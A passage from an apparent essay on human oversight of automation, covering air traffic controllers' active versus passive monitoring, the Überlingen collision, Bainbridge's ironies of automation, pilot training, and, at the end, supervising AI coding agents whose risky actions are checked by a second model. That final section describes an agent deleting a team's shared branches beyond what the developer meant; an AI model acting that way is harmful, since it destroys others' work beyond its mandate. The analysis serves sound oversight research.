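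The two sides interpret similar evidence about fatigue differently. *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l'alerte des cockpits* (Brémont, 2026) reports a survey of about 7,200 European pilots in which nearly three in four said they had briefly nodded off in the cockpit at least once in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, conducted the survey, and it relied on pilots' recollections. If these are even roughly accurate, a pilot alone in cruise would sometimes be asleep with nobody there to notice. Supporters of smaller crews claim the plan would manage fatigue better, presumably because the other pilot could sleep properly in a bunk. Vereinigung Cockpit replies that nobody has yet shown this.

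*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is preparing more specific requirements for AI, including in the cockpit. Such rules could eventually help a manufacturer argue that software can do some of the second pilot's checking, but approving a system that assists two pilots is a much smaller step than approving one that replaces either of them.

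## Air traffic controllers: active control and passive monitoring

In most of today's airspace, air traffic controllers actively control traffic rather than passively monitor it, although they work from a screen while pilots and autopilots fly the aircraft. *Designing for Safety* (Hoekstra, 2002) describes a system in which one controller, sometimes with a planner, is responsible for keeping all the aircraft in a sector (a block of airspace) apart, and pilots play no active part in this. A controller who issues every clearance is therefore in the loop of the traffic, even though other people and machines hold each aircraft's altitude.

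Being in the loop doesn't by itself make inaction safe. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode needs its operator's approval to fire, but aircraft keep flying if a controller does nothing, and two whose cleared paths cross may collide.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course for British trainee controllers, which requires aircraft to be at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Trainees also try to choose instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. For example, one aircraft may need to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. Clearing it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, then allowing the rest of the climb once they have passed, is safer than clearing it all the way up and planning to stop the climb if necessary.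 This lengthens the neglect time, which helps because a controller can talk to only one aircraft at a time.

### From clearances to exceptions

A controller moves onto the loop when conflicts between aircraft are resolved by someone or something else, which could be software on the ground or the flight crews themselves. Free flight, an idea US planners took up in the 1990s, would let crews choose their own routes and, at its most advanced stage, manoeuvre to avoid other aircraft. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) suggests that ground automation and free flight may have similar implications for controllers, who lose authority and information in both cases.

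The controller then has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the dilemma of management by exception. If two aircraft are converging and will be too close in six minutes, a controller who intervenes now will often interrupt crews who had the situation under control, and will take away the freedom that free flight was meant to give them. But waiting until the crews have clearly failed may leave the controller only one minute, with both aircraft already turning.

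### Controllers who only watch

Two simulator experiments compared the same controllers in active control and passive monitoring. In one, *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), a study for the FAA, 16 fully qualified controllers from 12 centres learned an invented sector and then worked four half-hour scenarios. They controlled the traffic as usual in two scenarios and only watched it in the others. New aircraft arrived about every two minutes at the low traffic level and every minute at the high one. The traffic they watched was a recording that an expert had controlled, so it contained no conflicts to catch.

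Metzger and Parasuraman scripted potential conflicts into their 2001 experiment. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of their paper, lists 14 certified controllers as participants, although the paper's abstract gives 18. Moderate traffic averaged 11 aircraft and heavy traffic 17. Participants detected conflicts and resolved them with clearances when they were in active control, but only clicked a button to report them when they were monitoring.

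The controllers missed significantly more conflicts in heavy traffic (65 percent) than in moderate traffic (15 percent). They did not miss significantly more when monitoring passively than when actively controlling traffic.

In heavy traffic, monitors reported conflicts 118 seconds later than active controllers. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 480 knots each close by about 31 nautical miles in that time, more than six times the required separation. Monitoring caused no such delay in moderate traffic. Averaged over both traffic levels, active controllers gave 251 seconds of warning and monitors 197. If the two levels count equally, these figures imply that monitors were about ten seconds faster in moderate traffic. The 118-second delay may be based on rather few detections, since controllers missed most of the conflicts in heavy traffic.

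Willems and Truitt found a similar pattern with a different measure. They telephoned the controllers during each scenario and asked questions such as which of two aircraft was higher. All the answers were on the screen, so the time to reply measured how quickly a controller could find them. Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present when monitoring heavy traffic as they did in the other three scenarios.

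There are reasons to doubt that result. Each scenario had only three questions about the present, so one or two hard ones could explain part of the gap. Judging by the degrees of freedom in their tests, Willems and Truitt seem to have treated each controller's three answers as if they came from three different people, which overstates the precision. Monitoring also had no effect on questions about the future, such as which aircraft would reach a point first. This is odd if predicting where aircraft will go depends on understanding where they are now, as Endsley's three levels imply. However, both experiments found a disadvantage for monitoring in heavy traffic but not in light traffic, which makes a chance result less likely.

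Controllers also remembered the traffic somewhat less well when they had only monitored it. After each of Willems and Truitt's scenarios, they matched labels to the aircraft on a frozen display, and they got more right when they had been in control. In the 2001 experiment, active controllers recalled 17 percent of altitudes and passive monitors 6 percent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Recall of lateral position was below 30 percent in both roles. These low figures are less alarming because controllers can read the altitudes on the screen. Earlier research that Willems and Truitt cited also found that controllers often forget an aircraft's exact altitude but remember that it is above another one. Poor recall of numbers is therefore weak evidence that a controller no longer understands the traffic situation.

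The evidence on workload is mixed. Willems and Truitt's controllers rated monitoring as less work than controlling, but Metzger and Parasuraman found no significant difference. This is probably because Willems and Truitt's monitors had nothing to find, while Metzger and Parasuraman's had to search for conflicts the whole time. *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller* (Hilburn and Pekela, 1999) summarises four further studies in which workload seemed to depend more on the amount of traffic than on whether it was in free flight. Those studies also found that controllers had difficulty monitoring free-flight traffic, though better displays might help.

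The controllers in Willems and Truitt's study rated their own awareness about the same in both roles, although their answers showed that it had fallen in heavy traffic. This may be the most worrying result, because a supervisor who asked them whether they were keeping up would have learned little.

These experiments tested people who were new to monitoring, for short periods, in unfamiliar airspace. Practice might reduce the delay, or years of quiet monitoring might increase it. How well the results apply to software is also uncertain, because in both experiments the controllers were watching traffic that supposedly separated itself. A program that resolves conflicts could at least show the controller its next planned action, while a crew choosing its own route may not share its plans.

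### An aid that misses a conflict

Most controllers already have some software that warns of conflicts, so it matters what happens when the software is wrong. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in simulated free flight. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

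In the 2001 experiment, taking away the controller's authority delayed detection but didn't increase misses. Here, by contrast, the aid made a miss more likely, which fits the laboratory studies of complacency. But a single conflict is too small a sample to show whether the aid does more harm than good overall.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet above southern Germany. A Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. One controller in Zurich was handling both. The official account of what followed is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

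The controller was working two positions because his colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years when night traffic was light. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he had five aircraft on two radar screens, including one approaching Friedrichshafen on a separate frequency. Maintenance had also degraded the system that warns controllers of conflicts. The official finding was that the visual warning was unavailable and that nobody in the room noticed the audible one, which sounded 32 seconds before the collision, although AIN describes the system as inoperative. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but maintenance had affected its telephone lines too.

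Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without the ground. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, the units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. The flight recorders give this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
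| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is telling them to climb. The commander replies, "He is guiding us down" |
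| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells Zurich about its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The controller was in the loop in that he had authority over the traffic and was issuing the clearances himself. But he noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation because he had been attending to other traffic on another screen. The BFU lists his late detection among the immediate causes, along with the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS instruction.

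The Tupolev's crew were discussing the other aircraft on their TCAS display about two and a half minutes before the collision, well before the controller spoke. The recordings suggest that they spent most of that time trying to work out where the Boeing was and at what height. This weakens the otherwise fair argument for free flight that a crew with the authority to turn might have used the time. When the controller finally mentioned the traffic's position, he said it was on their right, when it was actually on their left.

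### Two authorities, opposite orders

Either instruction would probably have worked alone. Both aircraft started at 36,000 feet and collided at 34,890. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller had planned, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the gap would have been wider. They collided because the two crews followed different plans. Adding a second safety system had created a kind of failure that could not have happened with the controller or TCAS alone.

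Neither TCAS nor the controller could correct the conflict between their instructions, because TCAS had no information about what the controller had said and the controller's screen didn't show TCAS instructions. He depended on the crews to report them. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after receiving theirs, by which time he had repeated his order to the Tupolev. This wasn't especially slow for two pilots in an emergency descent, one of whom had only just returned to his seat, but it was too late to help when only 36 seconds separated the TCAS instruction from the collision.

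That left the Tupolev's crew a few seconds to choose between the controller's instruction and the one from TCAS. The rules should have settled the choice beforehand, but the BFU found that the international regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the operators' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently because they were ambiguous. Four years before the collision, the National Research Council had already cited TCAS manoeuvres as an early example of controllers losing authority.

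International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller. This is sensible for a conflict between two aircraft, because their TCAS units coordinate their instructions, while a controller's order may be based on a radar picture several seconds old. The controller is briefly out of the loop for an aircraft that is following TCAS, but still responsible for the other aircraft around it. If a third aircraft is 1,000 feet below, the controller may have to move it without knowing how far the first one will descend.

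The same difficulty can arise wherever a person and a machine can both give instructions to one vehicle. Giving the person a veto solves it only if everyone who receives the instructions knows which to follow, and the person can see what the machine has instructed. Being more alert would have helped the controller at Überlingen by giving him more time, but he still wouldn't have known what TCAS was about to instruct the pilots to do.

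### What controllers have in 2026

Controllers still make the decisions that keep aircraft apart. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automates these decisions. The tools in use predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts, but don't suggest how to resolve them. Choosing which instruction to give an aircraft remains near the bottom of the scale of automation levels, after five decades of research on automating it.

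The largest new project in the United States, an AI system for managing airspace called SMART, is meant to predict conflicts further ahead. *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* (Pope, 2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence won a 12-year contract in June to build it. *FAA Eyes Palantir AI to Modernize Air Traffic Control* (Reyner, 2026), published before the contract was awarded, said SMART would extend conflict prediction from 15 minutes to two hours.

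A two-hour forecast can show that a sector will be crowded, and that holding some flights on the ground for a few minutes would relieve it, but it can't show which two aircraft will come too close reliably enough for a controller to resolve the conflict that far ahead. If the forecast speed of an aircraft flying at 480 knots is wrong by only 1 percent, the aircraft will be about 1.2 nautical miles out of place after 15 minutes and nearly 10 after two hours, which is about twice the required separation.

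SMART began limited operation around Washington in September 2026. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes it as a planning aid that combines 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing. It is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "This tool won't manage airspace". ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that FAA staff review every recommendation and that local managers can accept or reject its scheduling suggestions.

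The controllers who separate aircraft remain in the loop much as before, though their traffic should be easier to handle. The planners work under management by consent. How much their approval matters will depend on whether they can check a recommendation drawn from 200 streams of data. Barshi raised the same objection about dispatchers and computer-made flight plans. The planners do have more time than a Patriot operator, since a bad schedule usually causes delays long before it causes danger.

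Project Bluebird in Britain is testing whether software could do the controller's job. NATS, the country's main air traffic service, runs it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They have built a digital copy of British airspace and adapted the basic training course for controllers for use with software agents. The agents can practise on about 30 exercises and then take three half-hour tests they haven't seen. Instructors watch each test and write a report grading safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A certified assessor makes the final judgment.

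The project has put two prototypes through this process. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training material. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and repeatedly adjusts the paths to find safe and efficient ones. Hawk's instructions might be easier for a controller to supervise because they should resemble what a trained person would do. An optimiser like Falcon may find good solutions that controllers don't expect.

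Carvell and colleagues call their method "human-in-the-loop" testing, but the humans in it have a different role from the controllers described so far. The agent issues clearances in a simulator and an instructor grades its work, but the instructor's job isn't to approve each clearance or take over. A good grade would therefore show that an agent can control simplified traffic to a trainee's standard, but not that a person could supervise it safely. For now, the assessment also leaves out communication and human factors, the parts of the course closest to working with a human colleague.

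The closest system to an automated controller in continental Europe is ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Carvell and colleagues report that it relies more on hand-built rules of thumb than on recent AI, and that it was not yet in operation. Some in the industry doubt the general direction. In *Monitoring* (2022), CANSO, the trade body for air navigation services, asks whether pushing controllers into a monitoring role is the right approach.

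*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) considers a way to avoid making controllers monitor everything. Software would handle the "basic" flights, which need little attention, and the controller would handle the rest. The controller would be on the loop for the software's flights and stay in the loop for the others. This would keep the controller's skills in practice. Each aircraft would also have only one source of instructions, which removes the most obvious way for a collision like the one at Überlingen to happen again.

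But a conflict involves two aircraft, and software may be handling one while a controller handles the other. Both aircraft may then be moved, or neither. The system would need a rule for such pairs, such as giving both aircraft to the controller as soon as a conflict appears. That rule would return basic flights to the controller just when they were no longer basic. This would happen most often in heavy traffic, when the 2001 experiment found that monitors were almost two minutes late.

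## Training and design for people who must take over

A recent proposal would have software keep the easy flights and return the hard ones to a controller. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the difficulty with this approach in *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, cockpits. She argued that automating a process may expand the human operator's problems instead of eliminating them.

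### Bainbridge's argument

1. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine.
2. When the machine fails, they must take over. This takes manual skill, which fades without use. The fine judgment of how strongly to correct, and when, suffers most.
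3. It also takes knowledge of the process. People acquire this by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily the less they use it.
4. They need a picture of what the process is doing now, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
5. Takeovers happen when something is already wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and less work than usual, and probably has the reverse.
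6. Watching the machine is no easier. The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable.

It follows that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone, may need the most spending on training.

The second step fits the crossover model. A rusty operator who corrects too strongly or too late can make the process swing, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual, which helped them keep their skill. She thought this showed how much people value their skill.

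Later evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The slow decisions in Endsley and Kiris's study support the fourth. The sixth relies partly on Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, which is too strong, since the vigilance decrement is often modest. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, considers the problems still unresolved. It cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automation. But manual control keeps people informed about the thing they are controlling while taking their attention from others. Bainbridge herself reported Ephrath and Young's finding that manual control gave better overall performance when there was a single loop to manage, while an autopilot gave better performance in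 a busy cockpit simulator.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

The best test of the second and third steps is *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), in which 16 working Boeing 747-400 airline pilots each spent about five hours in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, 73 percent of it in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew with a copilot who was working with the researchers. He carried out routine tasks on request but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

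The 16 pilots first followed a programmed route with the autopilot on, then flew by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and then by hand without the flight director. Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error. On arrival, the pilots missed 4 of 48 speed targets with full automation, 11 with partial automation and 7 without the flight director. These differences were not statistically significant, even though only two of the pilots said they practised with everything off at least sometimes.

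The one large difference was that pilots missed more speed targets with more automation when they abandoned a landing and climbed away. They missed 12 of 32 with the flight director and autothrottle but only 2 of 32 without the flight director. Casner and colleagues had suspected from the arrivals that pilots might misunderstand the autothrottle when the autopilot is off. The crew at San Francisco also had this combination.

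The pilots did much worse on tasks that required thinking. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and a paper chart. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more when judging where to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and four missed descents they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

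Casner and colleagues then switched off the system that announces instrument failures and introduced three of them:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator is off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
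| All airspeed readings are false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots usually noticed quickly, so *n* in the takeover time budget was short, but *u* was long. Half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times before they had the aircraft under control.

About every two minutes, except during the failure events, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent of the time when they flew without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (*r* = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots keep their skills fresh by following along while the computer navigates, and that others don't follow along. That is plausible, but pilots who daydream in the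 simulator may simply do worse there, whatever they did in earlier years. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the size of any decline can only be inferred.

Hand-flying skills may also have declined more than these results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible. *Flying the Needles* measured how far pilots strayed on average, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can become less precise for years before exceeding a 300-foot limit.

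The main implication for training is that pilots should practise more than moving the controls. When they follow the flight director by hand, they practise handling the aircraft, but the computer still decides where to go. A more useful exercise removes both the flight director and the map, and requires the pilot to say where the aircraft is, what comes next and which instrument to believe. Much of this training is cheap. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that an expensive one was needed only to train fast, accurate reactions.

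### Practice by hand

US rules require airline training programmes to include several hand-flying exercises, including slow flight, departures and arrivals, and flight without reliable airspeed. For normal flights, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding guidance, encourages pilots to sometimes fly a whole departure or arrival by hand, and potentially a whole flight. It leaves the decision to the captain and advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, that lack scientific support.

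The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also non-binding, encourages manual practice in training and "when feasible" on normal flights, but recommends that airlines first assess the conditions carefully. Some European airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying.

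Good evidence links recent practice to accuracy, but practising with passengers on board carries some risk. EASA therefore wants airlines to use recorded flight data to watch for larger deviations. This monitoring may discourage pilots from practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of fewer than 25 airlines by the firm IDT, in which respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand for fear of showing up in that data. Some also said that inexperienced pilots practise least. An airline could reduce the fear by treating small deviations during declared practice as training information.

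Long-haul crews also lose practice because they share the flying. If four pilots divide the two landings of a return trip equally, each lands once every two trips. Air traffic controllers currently choose their own instructions all day, so ordinary work keeps them in practice. If software took over most of the traffic, they would need another way to stay in practice.

### Monitoring as a taught skill

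US rules require airlines to define what the monitoring pilot does and to train crews for it. The FAA recommends "mentally flying" the aircraft while the autopilot flies it, and checking the mode annunciator after every selection and every distraction. It also wants airlines to look for procedures that interfere with monitoring. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when crews were likely to be given new altitudes and radio frequencies. It dropped the requirement after noticing the conflict.

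The most concrete advice is about when to step in. The monitoring pilot first calls out a deviation, then suggests a correction, and takes the controls if the other pilot doesn't respond. An airline might set the limit at two unanswered challenges. A rule like this shortens *d*, the time needed to decide. It might well have helped at San Francisco, where each captain thought abandoning the landing was up to the other.

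It is less certain that training can make people better at monitoring. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring but question whether people can improve, because they struggle to keep their attention on a machine that seldom fails. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) treats monitoring as making sense of a situation rather than scanning instruments. On that view, telling pilots to look more often won't help much unless they also know what to expect to see.

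Barshi gives controllers similar advice. They should know which machine state suits the current traffic and keep a "proper paranoia", remembering that a very reliable system may still surprise them at any minute. He argues for this without data on whether controllers can sustain it. Mackworth's participants did no better when told to be on high alert, which is a reason to doubt that controllers can.

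### Failures without warning

Pilots often know which failure is coming in a simulator session. The FAA suggests adding unexpected failures and letting each scenario run until the aircraft has landed. If the trim system jams, for example, completing the first memorised steps shows very little about whether a pilot could fly the damaged aircraft to an airport.

PsyPost (2018) reports an experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues in which twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar small aircraft. Half knew beforehand what would fail and repeated the same failure several times. The others knew only that something would go wrong, and their failures came in mixed order with varying wind and timing. The second group took longer to identify problems during practice but used throttle and airspeed better in a surprise test that combined the two failures.

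The groups did about equally well in another surprise test, with a false airspeed reading that neither had practised. So the unpredictable training seems to have helped pilots apply what they had learned, without making them better at handling surprises in general. The tests also took place in the same session as the practice, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts. Even so, this is better evidence than exists for most cockpit training. Varying a scenario costs little more than repeating it, though it takes longer to grade fairly.

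Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than those who didn't. They suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. By 2018 the FAA, EASA and ICAO were all moving toward compulsory training for startle and surprise, but if every crew gets the same surprise in the same month, it can easily become familiar too.

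### Modes and limits

The FAA wants pilots to be able to predict what each mode will do to thrust and pitch, and to recognise when a failed sensor is giving the automation wrong data. It also advises airlines against ranking their automation in rigid levels. EASA refers airlines to the same guidance.

The instructors who couldn't predict HOLD show why this matters, and why a lecture may not be enough. Bainbridge thought that people who learn about a process only in the classroom will understand little of it and soon forget it. A better exercise would have pilots select a mode, predict the next change on the annunciator and watch what happens. Pilots can't rehearse every combination, so airlines have to choose the ones where a wrong guess would do most harm, such as when the autothrottle has stopped protecting the speed.

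Barshi wants the same for controllers, including an explanation of why the designers built the system as they did. At a more basic level, the Zurich controller in 2002 would have needed to know which of his warnings maintenance had affected.

### Drills for degraded control rooms

European licensing rules require air traffic controllers' refresher training to cover abnormal and emergency situations, and ICAO's competency framework for controllers includes managing degraded systems. These requirements determine what a course covers, but whether the training works depends on the drills.

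Bainbridge mainly warns that instructors can't simulate faults they haven't thought of. But they can teach general strategies by using faults the trainee doesn't know about. She also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

A drill based on Überlingen might remove the telephone lines and one of the conflict warnings without telling the controller which. The controller would have to find out what was missing, then call back a resting colleague or accept fewer aircraft. Both decisions are worth rehearsing because they help even if the controller never identifies the fault. With fewer aircraft to handle, a conflict is less likely to go unnoticed for long. There is little direct evidence on how much such drills improve performance in real outages, which are rare, so the case for them rests mostly on the accidents.

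### Displays that show what the machine will do

Training often compensates for a machine that doesn't show what it is doing. Barshi asks designers to show the current state, the next transition and any unmet condition that will prevent that transition. Showing the unmet condition would be especially useful when an aircraft is about to miss an altitude capture.

Bainbridge describes a related problem, in which automatic control hides a fault by correcting for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak, and a controller keeps the level constant by opening the inlet valve. The valve is normally 40 percent open, and the controller opens it another 2 percentage points every minute as the leak grows. The level starts to fall only when the valve is fully open, after 30 minutes, and a level alarm sounds some time after that. An alarm set to sound when the valve is 60 percent open would alert the operator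 after 10 minutes, at least 20 minutes before the level alarm.

Good displays also have drawbacks. Operators used to computer-generated displays may be lost without them in an emergency. Bainbridge also wondered whether operators learn less about the process from a display they understand without effort, because people remember information better when they had to think about it. If an operator has to follow the computer's reasoning, the computer must use methods and a speed that a person can follow. This may mean giving up a technically better solution, which could be a problem for Bluebird's Falcon.

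### Alerts in stages

People can't reliably watch for rare faults, so Bainbridge wanted alarms to do it, with further alarms to show when the first ones fail. She added that too many flashing red lights will confuse operators. One compromise is a graded alert that starts as a quiet caution and becomes more insistent as the time left to respond runs out.

The value of a staged alert depends on when its first stage comes. In the San Francisco crash, the caution sounded 11 seconds before impact, at about the last moment when adding power would have worked. The speed had fallen below the reference speed for landing 16 seconds before the caution. If a first alert had sounded then, even a crew that took 11 seconds to respond would have had 5 seconds to spare. But gusts briefly push many safe approaches below that speed, and a crew that hears the alert every week will probably learn to ignore it.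 Requiring the speed to stay low for 3 seconds before the alert sounds would remove many false alerts and still leave the same crew 2 seconds to spare.

Alerts can also depend on where the operator is looking. In 1981 William Rouse suggested that a computer might monitor operators' eye movements to check that they were scanning their instruments properly. Some cars now have cameras that alert drivers who look away from the road for more than a few seconds. Barshi doubts that makers of air traffic control equipment will do the same. A camera would not have detected the problem in Casner's simulator, where pilots who noticed that something was wrong couldn't work out what it was.

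### Handing over gradually

In a sudden takeover, a person gets full control before they fully understand the situation. In a gradual handover, the automation would keep some tasks while the person takes up others. Bainbridge proposed dividing the work this way when an emergency requires more actions than an operator has time for. The system would do some of them automatically, and a highly practised person would do the rest. In Merat and colleagues' experiment, drivers who got control back on a schedule did better, which also favours a planned handover.

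Handing over in stages only works while the automation can still do its part. An autopilot that has lost its airspeed data may have no safe task to keep. Each party may also think the other is in charge, as happened with HOLD. Pilots guard against this when they exchange control with each other. In the procedure the FAA recommends, one says "You have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "You have the flight controls" and looks to confirm it. Even so, the FAA warns that after a sudden takeover both pilots may end up flying, with nobody monitoring. A machine that hands over in stages would need an equally clear way to confirm each stage.

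### Giving tasks back

Adaptive automation changes how work is divided between the human and the machine during operation. It can take over tasks when the human is busy, or return a task at intervals so that they stay in practice. Bainbridge suggested the simplest version, a short period of manual control in every shift.

In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues tested whether briefly returning an automated task to people would help them notice later automation failures. They used much the same flight tasks as in their complacency experiment. Partway through, some participants took over the automated monitoring task for ten minutes before it was automated again. They then caught significantly more of the automation's failures than participants for whom the task had stayed automated throughout. This is encouraging, but the experiment showed a benefit over minutes in a laboratory, and an airline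 would want one that lasted for months.

Deciding when to shift tasks is harder if the goal is to manage workload. In an experiment that Bainbridge describes, Chu and Rouse let the computer take over decisions if one task was waiting while the operator was controlling by hand, or if three tasks were waiting while an autopilot was on. Operators may not cooperate with such a scheme. In another study she cites, they did roughly the opposite of what a designer would want, letting the computer assign most tasks when there was little work and overriding it much more often when there was a lot.

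Every transfer of a task between operator and computer can also cause mode confusion, because the operator has to know who is doing each task. Scheduled transfers are easier to keep track of than those triggered by a computer's estimate of the operator's workload. They can still come at a bad time, so the operator needs to be able to postpone them. Faking failures to keep operators alert is a poorer alternative, since Bainbridge expected it to make them stop trusting the system.

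### When the window is too short

Training can shorten the time a person needs to understand a problem and decide what to do, but it can't make an engine speed up faster or a radio signal arrive sooner. For some hazards that allow only a few seconds, training can't help a person respond in time. If a process takes 3 seconds to respond and a person needs at least 1 second to react, nobody can meet a 3-second limit.

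Most of the accidents described earlier allowed more time than that, and in those cases training could help a lot, though it would not make people dependable. Suppose operators have 7 seconds to respond, and untrained operators take 7 seconds on average, with times that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Half of them will be too late. If training cuts the average to 5 seconds with the same spread, about 16 percent will still be too late. Two more seconds of warning would cut that to about 2 percent. The true failure rates would probably be higher, because real response times tend to include a few very long ones and crews in a simulator half expect trouble.

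Bainbridge set a similar limit on what operators can be expected to handle. If they have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, responses practised until they require no thought can give operators more time. A failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

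The Patriot's automatic mode was fast enough in 2003 but did not meet her condition that the automatic response be reliable. Better training would not have given its operators more time to check a doubtful classification.

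## Supervising AI systems from on the loop

Some people who supervise AI agents now depend on the kind of automatic response that Bainbridge wanted for very fast failures. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August, in new sessions on several subscription plans, a second AI model would check the riskier actions by default, so the user could watch or do something else.

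### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from a log of real incidents. A developer tells such an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The developer means only the branches on their own computer, but the agent lists those on the team's shared server, picks out the ones that look old and issues a command to delete them.

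If the agent asks the developer to approve each step, this is management by consent. Each command waits on the screen until the developer responds, so the developer has time to read it and can reject it.

If the agent runs by itself, the command might appear and finish within one second. A developer who needs 2 seconds to notice it, 5 to understand it and 1 to press the stop key is 7 seconds too late. This developer has the authority to stop the agent and may be watching closely, but is out of the loop for that command. The same developer can be on the loop for a slower mistake. If the agent starts a 20-minute rewrite of the wrong file and the developer stops it after 5 minutes, only 5 minutes of work are lost.

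People also have more time when they can undo an action, which is rarely possible in an aircraft. If a colleague's computer still holds the deleted branches, the team can restore them, so a developer who notices the next morning is still within *W*.

### How often people approve and interrupt

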